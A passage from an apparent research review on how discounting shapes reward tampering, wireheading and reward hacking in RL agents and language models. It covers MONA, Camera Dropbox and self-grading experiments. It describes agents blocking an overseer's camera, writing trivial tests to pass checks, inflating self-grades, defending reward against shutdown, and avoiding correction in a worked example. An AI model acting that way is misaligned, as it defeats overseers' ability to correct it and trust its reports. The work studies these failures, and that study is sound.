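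Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion about the delusion box when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. A reward maximiser then has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. The reward maximiser has to fake only its reward, so it can still see the rest of the world, including any threats.

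Once an agent has fixed its reward at the maximum, it gets the same reward for every action while the reward lasts, so it loses nothing by protecting that reward. It has some reason to do so at any γ above 0, and more reason at a higher γ. If the agent has a probability p of losing its reward permanently after each step, removing the risk raises its return by a fraction γp/(1−γ). For a risk of one in a thousand, that is 0.9 per cent at γ = 0.9, 9.9 per cent at 0.99 and about 100 per cent at 0.999. If trying to remove the risk had a 5 per cent chance of ending the reward at once, the agent with γ = 0.9 would not try, but the other two would.

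One reply is that the agent might disable itself instead, by editing its own forecast so that it expects with certainty to survive. This would be much easier than removing every threat. But if the agent judges the edit by its current forecast, it will see that the edit doesn't make the reward last longer, so it has no reason to make it.

The reply is more plausible if the agent can overwrite its whole return, not just each step's reward. No later event could lower a return fixed at the maximum, so the agent would have nothing to protect. The discount factor γ would no longer matter either, because there would be no future rewards to discount.

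Everitt and colleagues accept that a wireheaded agent might not care whether people shut it down, but leave open when this would happen. It probably happens when the altered function assigns the maximum value to every possible future, including those in which the agent is off. If the reward arrives only while the hardware is running, the agent still has a reason to stay on. Aslanides's agent stopped doing anything useful after it modified itself, but nothing in its grid could take the reward away, so the demonstration doesn't show how it would respond to a threat.

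An agent might also destroy itself for a brief burst of reward. Suppose it can run a damaging current through its own circuits to get 100r for one step and nothing afterwards. Honest work is worth 50r at γ = 0.98 and 200r at γ = 0.995, so only the agent with γ = 0.98 destroys itself. Short horizons make this failure more likely, while long horizons favour seizing lasting control of the reward signal and defending it.

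Even a harmless wireheader is useless to its designers, who would probably block the route it took and train another agent. Each fix would leave only slower or harder routes, which a short-sighted or weak agent wouldn't take but a far-sighted and capable one might. Early failures of this kind may therefore be weak evidence of how a later, more capable agent would behave.

### Changing what the agent maximises

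Another approach is to keep the horizon and change the objective so that tampering no longer seems worthwhile to the agent. In the formula for k, this means lowering R, the value the agent expects from each step after tampering, until it is no higher than r. Wireheading is then not worthwhile at any γ.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to do this that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on agents that can rewrite their own code. A standard agent plans to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ is the reward function in use then. If it changes the function, it counts the higher rewards that follow. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θ_now), so it judges every future state by the function it has when it chooses. The robot from Bista's room would then have no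 reason to make the computer record +10 at every step, because its current function gives no more reward for sitting beside the computer than for sitting anywhere else.

The paper gives the example of a hypothetical agent that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the function, or step on tiles that change how much rocks and diamonds are worth. A standard agent uses the tiles to make both valuable and collects both. Current-reward-function agents don't use the tiles, but one that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user. Another version, which plans as if its current function would govern all its future actions, neither seeks nor avoids the correction.

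These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could see the reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it was willing to cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues prove related results for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. If an agent judges future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time, it does best by rewriting that function to always return the maximum, which gives it the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ). If it judges them by its current function and foresees the effects of changing itself, it makes only harmless changes. Both results hold for short and long horizons, which is strong evidence that the objective matters more than γ for this kind of tampering.

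The second agent could still feed its current utility function false information. A chess player that does not rewrite its utility function might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) tries to prevent this by making utility depend on the agent's model of the world instead of directly on its observations. In one example, the agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value of a variable that can change at random every fourth step. If it watches the variable, it is right 87.5 per cent of the time. If it uses a delusion box to control what it sees, it can only guess and is right half the time, so it leaves the box alone.

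In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard uses the same idea to explain why a person might refuse an addictive drug. Hibbard's model of the world predicts that addiction would destroy his current concern for health and family, and he judges that outcome bad by his present values.

Hibbard shows only that the approach works in particular examples. The designer also has to describe the goal in terms that match something in the agent's learned model, which may be difficult for a goal such as keeping a particular person healthy. Majha and colleagues add that an agent able to edit its own memory might replace its beliefs with whichever ones bring the most reward. They are unsure whether an agent that updated its beliefs correctly would have an incentive to do this.

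Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. For each action, the agent forecasts the reward it will observe and, separately, the reward implied by its beliefs about the utility function. It may take the action only if the two forecasts agree. If the chess player considers rigging its sensor, the first forecast is a near-certain reward of 1, but the second reflects the agent's uncertainty about whether the position is a win. The forecasts disagree, so the agent may not rig the sensor, and nobody has to list the ways of tampering in advance. The proof covers only a single action, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify the initial beliefs reliably.

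The discount factor still matters for some of these agents. In Hibbard's example, blinding itself hurts the agent only at later steps, so a longer horizon strengthens the safeguard, and a myopic agent would have no reason to avoid blinding itself.

By contrast, resisting correction becomes more attractive as an agent discounts less. Suppose a current-reward-function agent earns 1 per step from a mistaken reward function, and a user will correct it in 20 steps, after which its actions will earn nothing under its current reward function. It can avoid the correction by spending five unrewarded steps now. At γ = 0.9, its return is 8.8 if it accepts the correction and 5.9 if it avoids it, so it accepts. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 18.2 and 95.1, so it avoids the correction.

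## Do agents with shorter horizons tamper less in experiments?

In the experiments that test this most directly, researchers kept the reward the same and changed only how far ahead an agent optimised. Shorter horizons reduced tampering and other reward hacking that takes several steps to produce reward. They don't protect against exploits that produce reward immediately. Most of the agents were small and the tasks artificial, and only one of the studies compared several values of γ.

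### How MONA separates foresight from reward

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent maximises its whole expected return. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep only the reward for the present step, which amounts to setting γ = 0, and add a second reward for the same step. In state sᵢ, the agent then picks the action aᵢ with the highest total:

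rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The instantaneous reward, rᴵ, is the environment's reward for the action. The approval, rᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take the early steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why those steps are useful.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high return. Suppose Bista's robot needs ten steps to reach the computer that stores its reward. Under ordinary training, the high rewards it then gets reinforce all ten steps. Under MONA, each step earns only its own reward and approval, and an overseer who sees the robot heading away from the charger has no reason to approve, even without knowing what the robot plans to do.

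Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what ordinary agents and MONA agents have an incentive to control. They draw the actions, states and rewards as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. An ordinary agent's action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and every state affects a reward the agent is maximising. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the two rewards for the current step.

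Under the theorem, the agent still has a reason to mislead whoever gives the approval. The theorem also assumes that the approval doesn't depend on later events. If the overseer waits to see what happens before approving, the diagram needs an arrow from later states to the current step's approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control those states.

Setting γ to 0 is therefore only part of the safeguard. The same paper proves that if the approval equals the best return the agent could get from the next state onwards, a MONA agent follows a policy that is also optimal for an ordinary agent. As in Pitis's result, a myopic agent then behaves like a far-sighted one. If the environment's reward favours tampering, such approval does too. MONA protects against tampering when the foresight comes from an overseer whose own plans wouldn't include tampering.

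### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a gridworld that tests MONA on a simple kind of sensor tampering. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom-left corner. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and −0.01 for every step. A camera looks along the bottom row, and the episode ends when a box goes into the hole in view of the camera. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can put both in the hole by first blocking the camera's view with one of them.

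An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps subtract less than 0.5 from the reward, while the second box adds 1. An agent that plans for the whole episode therefore gets the most reward by blocking the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues produced the approval by computing a policy that delivers one box and stops, then rewarding the agent for reaching states from which that policy would do well. The agent planned by value iteration with a fixed number of sweeps, so it looked exactly that many steps ahead. Its horizon was set by a hard limit, like Holtman's, rather than by a discount factor.

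When approval was accurate, an agent that looked one step ahead did the intended task. As the team lengthened the horizon, the agent began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where this took few steps. With a long enough horizon, it always tampered.

The team then added random noise to the approval, to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. Agents with very short horizons now often failed, because they had little besides the approval to guide them. Agents that looked further ahead could make up for bad approval by taking more of the environment's reward into account. In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the method's developers, put the safe range under noisy approval at roughly 5 to 15 steps. He explained that noise raises the minimum horizon the agent needs for the task, but hardly changes the horizon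 at which tampering starts, because that depends on how many steps the tampering takes.

| Approval | Very short horizon | Middling horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | intended task | intended task, then tampering from some starting positions | tampering |
| Noisy | frequent failure | intended task | tampering |
| None | failure | intended task, but only with a longer horizon | tampering |

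Agents given no approval tampered less than agents given very noisy approval, but were worse at the task.

Another version of the game tested the argument that short horizons work best against slow tampering. It had four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it tampered. This fits the argument, but a designer has to know how many steps the quickest exploit takes to make use of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that designers usually won't know this and will have to guess cautiously.

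The contrast also held for neural networks, which the team trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures from the original team's released data. Agents with ordinary training tampered 91.5 per cent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0 and 99.9 per cent for MONA agents.

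MONA could have produced this result just by keeping agents from discovering the exploit. To check, the original team started some agents with a policy that always tampered. Training with MONA stopped the tampering in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn the task. This is good evidence that the change in incentives itself reduces tampering.

### Easy tests and wrong programs

A second experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a two-step task. The model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the correct output. Then it wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The reward for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the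 program.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary training and ten with MONA, and graded both kinds the same way. In ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced the way the model had written its tests, whereas in MONA each step's reward reinforced only that step.

| Training | Reward measured in training | Score on held-out tests | Tests the model learned to write |
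|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | higher | lower | one trivial case, often ten times over |
| MONA | lower | higher | more varied cases |

The held-out tests were high-quality and played no part in the reward. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, one agent with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents' programs often just returned a fixed value.

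Moderate discounting probably wouldn't have prevented this, because easy tests raise the model's reward just one step later. Suppose they raise the program's reward by 0.4. Even if the model lost its entire grade for test quality, which is worth at most 0.1, writing easy tests would increase its discounted return at any γ above 0.25. Easy tests are still correct, so the model would lose less than the full grade, and the threshold for γ would be even lower.

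It is less obvious why the MONA agents didn't write easy tests anyway. Filan pointed out to Lindner that a trivial test is correct and should therefore get full marks. Lindner replied that the grader probably gave somewhat higher marks to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The model also had no initial tendency to write trivial tests, and MONA gave it no incentive to start. The team didn't try a grader that judged correctness alone. So MONA removed the later reward for easy tests, but the grader's marking may be part of the reason the agents wrote good ones.

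### Limits of MONA

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could list the inputs from its tests and write a program that returned the expected answer to each one. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, though more often under ordinary training, and that the penalty for long programs limited it. The developers argue that a single bad step is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many. Detecting it requires steps small enough for an overseer to judge, which may severely restrict a very capable agent.

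Multi-step exploits can also return depending on how approval is determined. A third experiment, on loan decisions, showed the same contrast between MONA and ordinary training, but the exploit reappeared when the team based approval on how a frozen model completed the task. The trained agent no longer had an incentive to cooperate with its later self, but it did have an incentive to influence the frozen model.

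Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer approves steps that would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out, so the team generally prefers that the overseer judge how useful a step would be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. Asking a prediction market is riskier, because traders may foresee that an exploit will bring high reward and bid accordingly without telling anyone about it. If the overseer watches the whole episode and uses the final reward as approval, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

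Knowing more doesn't always make an overseer safer. Filan and Lindner discussed an overseer who can predict that a plan will succeed but not how. An overseer who can't predict the plan's success has no reason to approve it, and one who fully understands the plan will reject it. An overseer between the two may approve it because they expect a good result. Lindner thought this middle case was less likely than the other two but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

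Real overseers would often be learned models, and there is little evidence yet on how well these work with MONA. Heath trained two simple classifiers for Camera Dropbox, one to predict the intended behaviour and the other to predict tampering, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never tampered, but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations were run only once. The result doesn't show that learned approval is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to tamper.

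Lengthening the horizon doesn't always make an agent better at getting reward, either, which makes it hard to prove general guarantees. Farquhar and colleagues describe a choice between two paths:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one or three steps ahead takes the upper path, but one that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. A discount factor wouldn't cause the two-step agent's mistake, since the upper path's return is higher at every γ. A short horizon could also lead an agent to begin a long exploit by accident, if the first steps gave high reward. The team considers this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such exploits.

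A long horizon doesn't guarantee an exploit either. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. Under both methods, the agents ended up bidding as high as their limits allowed. The ordinarily trained agents tried several ways to coordinate, including hints in their messages and coded bids, but never settled on one. The team attributes this failure to problems with the learning set-up.

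Lindner told Filan that the team had also hoped to demonstrate MONA in realistic settings but hadn't managed to. The existing results are best read as evidence about incentives in simple cases where the researchers already knew the exploit.

### Circling for praise

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, varied γ itself in experiments where people trained an agent by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. Trainers tend to give more reward than punishment, even to agents that perform badly. This often creates what Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, a loop that brings the agent a net reward each time round. If the task ends when the agent reaches the goal, the reward stops too, so a far-sighted agent may collect more by repeating the loop.

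Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each of the last three steps to the goal, and an average of 0.5 per step while the agent walks in a circle. If the agent has to choose between going straight to the goal and circling forever, its returns are:

| γ | Going to the goal | Circling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | goal |
| 0.7 | 2.19 | 1.67 | goal |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5 | circle |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 50 | circle |

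The agent's choice changes at a γ of about 0.79. A larger reward at the goal would raise that threshold, but trainers can't easily offset 50 points' worth of circling by pressing a key.

In the first experiment, the agent had to drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth. Knox and Stone took models of the feedback from 19 earlier trainers and changed only γ. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. With every model, the agent collected more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. This is a clear case of reward hacking that gets worse with a longer horizon. The experiment's main weakness is that the trainers had originally taught a myopic agent and might have treated a far-sighted one differently.

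The second experiment dealt with this by having 42 people train agents that already used the γ being tested. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal 19 moves away. The higher γ was, the fewer agents learned to get there reliably. Compared with γ = 0, the drop in success was statistically significant at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, but not at γ = 0.7. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Some trainers of far-sighted agents adapted by punishing more than they rewarded, but half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a positive circuit.

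Heavier discounting fixed the problem, but so did changing the task. When the agent went back to the start after reaching the goal and kept collecting reward, success was about the same at every γ below 1. Reaching the goal no longer ended the praise, so the agent had no reason to avoid the goal.

With that change, long horizons also had an advantage. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal. Only one of 14 did at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values. However, the agents in this version could plan thoroughly over the whole grid. When a different planner concentrated on nearby squares, agents with γ = 0.99 again did much worse, probably because squares where they had already received praise looked better than ones they hadn't visited.

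These agents exploited a habit of their trainers. None of them wireheaded, since they couldn't touch the keys or change the feedback. The experiments support the wider claim that steep discounting can prevent reward hacking, but provide little evidence about an agent that could take control of its reward.

### Exploits that pay immediately

In all these cases, the exploit is worthwhile only because of reward at later steps. When the reward comes first and the harm later, steep discounting can make an exploit more attractive. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this with the game Snake, in which eating a seed brought a reward of 20 and lengthened the snake by one square. They added a "drug" that brought k times as much reward but lengthened the snake by u squares, which made it harder for the snake to avoid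 running into itself.

They call pursuing the drug "wireheading", by analogy with addiction. It isn't wireheading under the definition used here, because the agent only eats an item that the designers put on the board.

Their analysis compares the drug's extra immediate reward with the most future reward that eating it could cost. On an n-by-n board, a snake of initial length L₀ can eat at most n² − L₀ seeds before it fills the board. This gives a sufficient condition for the agent to choose the drug at the expense of its later score:

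(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

A lower γ makes the left side larger, so the condition is easier to meet. Behzadan and colleagues write that their experiment with k = 6 satisfies it. But with γ = 0.9, n = 8 and L₀ = 4, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. To meet the condition, γ would have to be below about 0.083, or k above 55. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent could still come to prefer the drug. However, the experiment doesn't confirm the analysis in the way the paper claims.

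A rough calculation shows how the horizon should matter. Suppose the snake eats one item every five moves and never crashes. With the experiment's values of k = 6 and u = 8, it has room for seven drugs or 60 seeds:

| γ | Return from seven drugs | Return from 60 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 169 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 691 | 369 |
| 0.999 | 823 | 1,034 |

Of these three agents, only the most far-sighted prefers seeds. The experiment used γ = 0.9, at which a well-trained agent should strongly prefer the drug. The trained agents ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference wasn't significant. They also scored lower than agents for which the drug had no effect. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that training may have left the agents stuck with mediocre policies. They never varied γ, so the effect of the horizon in this game remains a prediction.

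The evidence is stronger for language models that grade their own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* begins with a proof that holds for every discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an honest step earns at most r < 1 on average, and the agent can always tamper to get 1. Tampering at every step returns 1/(1−γ), while an honest step followed by the best possible future returns at most r + γ/(1−γ). Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r, which does not depend on γ. If r is 0.6, a completely myopic agent (γ = 0) and one with γ = 0.999 both gain at least 0.4 by tampering now.

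The experiments used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles. In one condition, the grade a model gave itself was its reward. In a second, it graded itself but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it did not grade itself and its reward came from the same outside measure.

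When its own grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside reward and no self-grading, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Averaged over training, Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Llama was overconfident about its summaries even when its grades didn't affect the reward, but control of the reward made the inflation much worse. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap between grades and accuracy was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can inflate its grades and still learn the task.

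The paper doesn't compare discount factors, but its training already used a horizon of one round. Only the reward from a given round reinforced the model's answer and grade in that round. Shortening the horizon further could not have reduced the inflation, because an inflated grade raised the reward in the same round. Taking the grade out of the reward removed much of the inflation.

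## Do trained agents take on the time preference they were trained with?

Most of the calculations so far describe a planner, an agent that works out which policy has the highest discounted return and then follows it. If a designer changes the planner's γ, its choices change as the arithmetic predicts. But most large systems are trained neural networks, which needn't contain γ anywhere.

In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the network takes a state as input and gives a probability for each action. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm computes the discounted return that followed each action and adjusts the network so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more likely. The discount factor γ affects the size and direction of these adjustments. After training, developers keep the network and no longer need the formula for the return.

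Suppose a network trained with γ = 0.75 learns to take a reward of 100 at step 3 instead of 110 at step 4, as in Gan and colleagues' example. It may have learned to discount each step by a quarter, or it may just as well have learned to take whichever reward comes first. Both rules earn the same return in training, so training favours neither. They differ only when the agent meets a new choice, such as 100 now or 200 one step later. A planner with γ = 0.75 would wait, because 200 × 0.75 is 150, but a network that takes whichever reward comes first would take the 100.

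### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent does not optimise reward itself. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and carrying it away. The robot may later learn that the button exists and that pressing it changes the robot's own network. On Turner's account, it still has no reason to press the button, because its habits concern rubbish and pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing at their expense.

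This doesn't contradict the theorems about optimal policies. In value iteration, a large reward anywhere in the environment raises the value of every state from which the agent could reach it, so a planner finds wireheading whenever it is worthwhile. A policy-gradient network, however, learns only from rewards it has received. An agent that picks at random among four moves would make a particular series of 20 moves about once in a trillion attempts. If tampering requires such a series and no part of it is rewarded on its own, training may never reinforce it, whatever γ is. The earlier formula for how long an agent will prepare to wirehead would be of little help in predicting this agent's behaviour.

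*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, records the main objection, from the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner's case is most convincing for methods like PPO, which build habits without searching ahead. It is weaker for agents that plan with a model of their own reward, and Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead.

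*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* takes a position in between. It describes an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and learned estimates of future reward. The agent pursues whatever has a high estimate, which might be food or friendship. The estimates change only when reward differs from what the agent expected. A child who knows that sweets bring reward already expects that reward. If the child later learns that a certain brain signal accompanies it, the reward is still no surprise, so the child develops little desire for the signal. The agent is therefore more likely to end up with a weak desire for reward that competes with its other desires than with an overriding one.

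Discounting should have a lasting effect on an agent of this kind, because the agent learns to estimate discounted returns. In Bista's room, its estimates would be the 10, 8 and 6.2 computed with γ = 0.9. Training with a lower γ would lower its estimates for distant squares, at least in rooms like the ones it has learned about.

One part of Turner's argument is weaker for language models. The robot forms habits about rubbish before it has any concept of reward, but a language model has already learned about reward from text when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it. There is little direct evidence. *Satisfied, Not Solving* cites an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language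 models on tasks with exploitable rewards, and the models later tampered with their own reward on rare occasions.

### Long-term aims from short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, warns against assuming that an agent trained with γ = 0 will be short-sighted. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of ways such training could produce a far-sighted agent, credits Ngo with the point that the reward for a single step can reflect long-term consequences. It usually has to for the agent to be useful, as with MONA's approval.

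Ngo's argument uses the same algebra as Pitis's result, in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be the trainer's score for action a in state s. A far-sighted agent with discount factor γ has the same best policy if its reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the best score available in the next state).

Suppose the trainer scores the robot's three moves to the charger at 6.2, 8 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives 6.2 − 7.2 = −1, 8 − 9 = −1, and 10, which are the original rewards from Bista's room. A network that works out the whole route to choose its next move would do equally well under both schemes, so training with γ = 0 doesn't stop a network from learning to plan.

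Training may also fail to prevent a model from wanting some distant outcome, which is different from planning ahead to find the move with the best score. A model that cares about something years away, and meanwhile does whatever scores well, receives the same updates as a model that cares only about the score. *Non-myopia stories* notes, in discussing one unusual case, that training would select against a model that gave up immediate reward for such an aim, but that this pressure ends when training does. Ordinary discounted training has a similar gap, because γ weights only the steps within an episode. If nothing after the episode affects the reward, training neither encourages nor discourages concern for what happens then.

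Ngo also doubts that short-sighted training would prevent manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer scores each paragraph by predicting how the book will turn out. To reward the agent for planning a good book, the overseer must be able to predict the book in detail. But if the planned book contains effective propaganda, an overseer who predicts it in detail may be persuaded by it.

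Defenders of short-sighted training accept that it needn't produce a short-sighted mind, but argue that it makes the trainer's mistakes less dangerous. A small error in a long-run reward can make an extreme plan the best one, as when an agent in a boat-racing game goes round in circles collecting points. An overseer who judged individual moves would probably not approve the circling, and a dangerous plan would need many such approvals. MONA's results in simple games support this argument. Ngo also concedes that a myopically trained agent has less incentive to seek out states in which it can raise its own reward. The warning is a good reason not to infer an agent's aims from its γ, but it doesn't show how often γ = 0 would lead to long-term aims.

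### Language models trained with a discount

A simple way to test whether γ shapes behaviour is to measure the length of a language model's answers. Developers nearly always train language models with γ = 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) compared this with γ below 1 in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They treated each reasoning token (a word or part of a word) as one step. A correct answer after K reasoning tokens earned a reward of γᴷ, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

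If γ = 1 − ε and ε is very small, a policy that succeeds with probability p, and takes L steps on average when it does, has a return of about

p × (1 − ε(L − 1)).

When γ is close enough to 1, accuracy matters most, and length only decides between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove this for Blackwell-optimal policies. With a lower γ, brevity can outweigh accuracy. Suppose the model can save 48 tokens per answer by reasoning less carefully. With γ = 0.9999, this raises its return only if it loses less than about 0.5 per cent of its correct answers. The limit rises to 4.7 per cent with γ = 0.999 and 38 per cent with γ = 0.99.

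The team tested two models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on the harder MATH:

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Mean tokens, γ = 1 | Mean tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

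On GSM8K, discounting shortened Qwen's answers by 22 per cent and Llama's by 13 per cent, with no significant change in accuracy. Two larger models also gave shorter answers on several tests whose problems were of the same general kind as those in their training set but not included in it.

However, the team reported results for the γ that gave the shortest answers among those that preserved accuracy in training. The table therefore shows that a suitable discount exists for each case, not that discounting generally preserves accuracy. For another model, Qwen3 1.7B, heavier discounting kept shortening answers but could also make them less accurate. Discounting the whole response instead of just the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5 to 1 per cent, partly because the model sometimes left zeros off long numbers.

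The strength of the learned habit also depends on the training algorithm. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, point out that GRPO, the algorithm that Ayoub and colleagues used, can magnify small differences in reward. It samples a group of answers to each question and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. Suppose a group has eight correct answers, four with 170 tokens and four with 218. With γ = 0.9999, their rewards differ by only about half a per cent, but rescaling turns them into scores of about +1 and −1. A group with four right and four wrong answers would get the same scores. So on easy questions, the pressure to be brief is almost as strong at γ = 0.9999 as at γ = 0.99.

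Kassenaar and colleagues removed this rescaling. They also object that a single discount encourages brevity equally on easy and difficult questions. Their model instead first chooses whether to respond quickly, reason briefly or reason at length. The first two modes have their own discounts and length limits, and the third has neither. On held-out MATH problems, mean length fell 41 per cent, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.782. The length limits probably account for some of the reduction in length.

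Discounting did more harm when agents had to act over many turns. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on tasks that involve several phone-style apps, such as moving one alarm and disabling the others. After each turn, the agent earned reward for any increase in the share of the task's requirements it had met. Discounting shortened the agents' attempts but caused the agents to fail hard tasks, and γ = 1 worked better for all three sizes of model. The largest model completed 57 per cent of the standard test tasks when trained with a rival method that used the same progress rewards and its default γ of 0.95, compared with 79 per cent when trained with the team's own method. Ma and colleagues attribute the rival method's poor results to its discount.

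This may be because a turn in which the agent only looks something up earns no reward itself, so its return is γ times that of the next turn. At γ = 1 it gets the same credit as the next turn, but at γ = 0.95 it gets 5 per cent less. Training with a discount therefore favours acting over checking first, even when checking makes the action succeed.

These experiments are good evidence that γ shapes a network's learned behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. But they measured length and success on tasks close to those in training, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to reason briefly also favours near-term reward in other situations.

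### A network that missed the discounted optimum

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, published in November 2026, Chase Metoyer trained PPO agents with γ = 0.99 on DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of nearly 1 if the agent is quick and less if it is slow. To encourage exploration, Metoyer also gave the agent three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the agent satisfies it. The drive, D, is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 0.75. At each step the agent receives extra reward equal to the fall in D.

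Some agents had another action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it is a form of wireheading because it changes the numbers that determine the reward without satisfying any need in the game. Agents learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second game, they succeeded in none of the 20 runs with the action and all 20 without it.

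The obvious explanation is that resetting paid better than solving, but Metoyer shows that it didn't. Without discounting, the extra rewards in an episode of T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T,

because everything in between cancels. D can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75, however often the agent resets its needs. With γ below 1, the terms in between no longer cancel exactly, but what remains can only lower the total. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore gets a return of at most 0.75.

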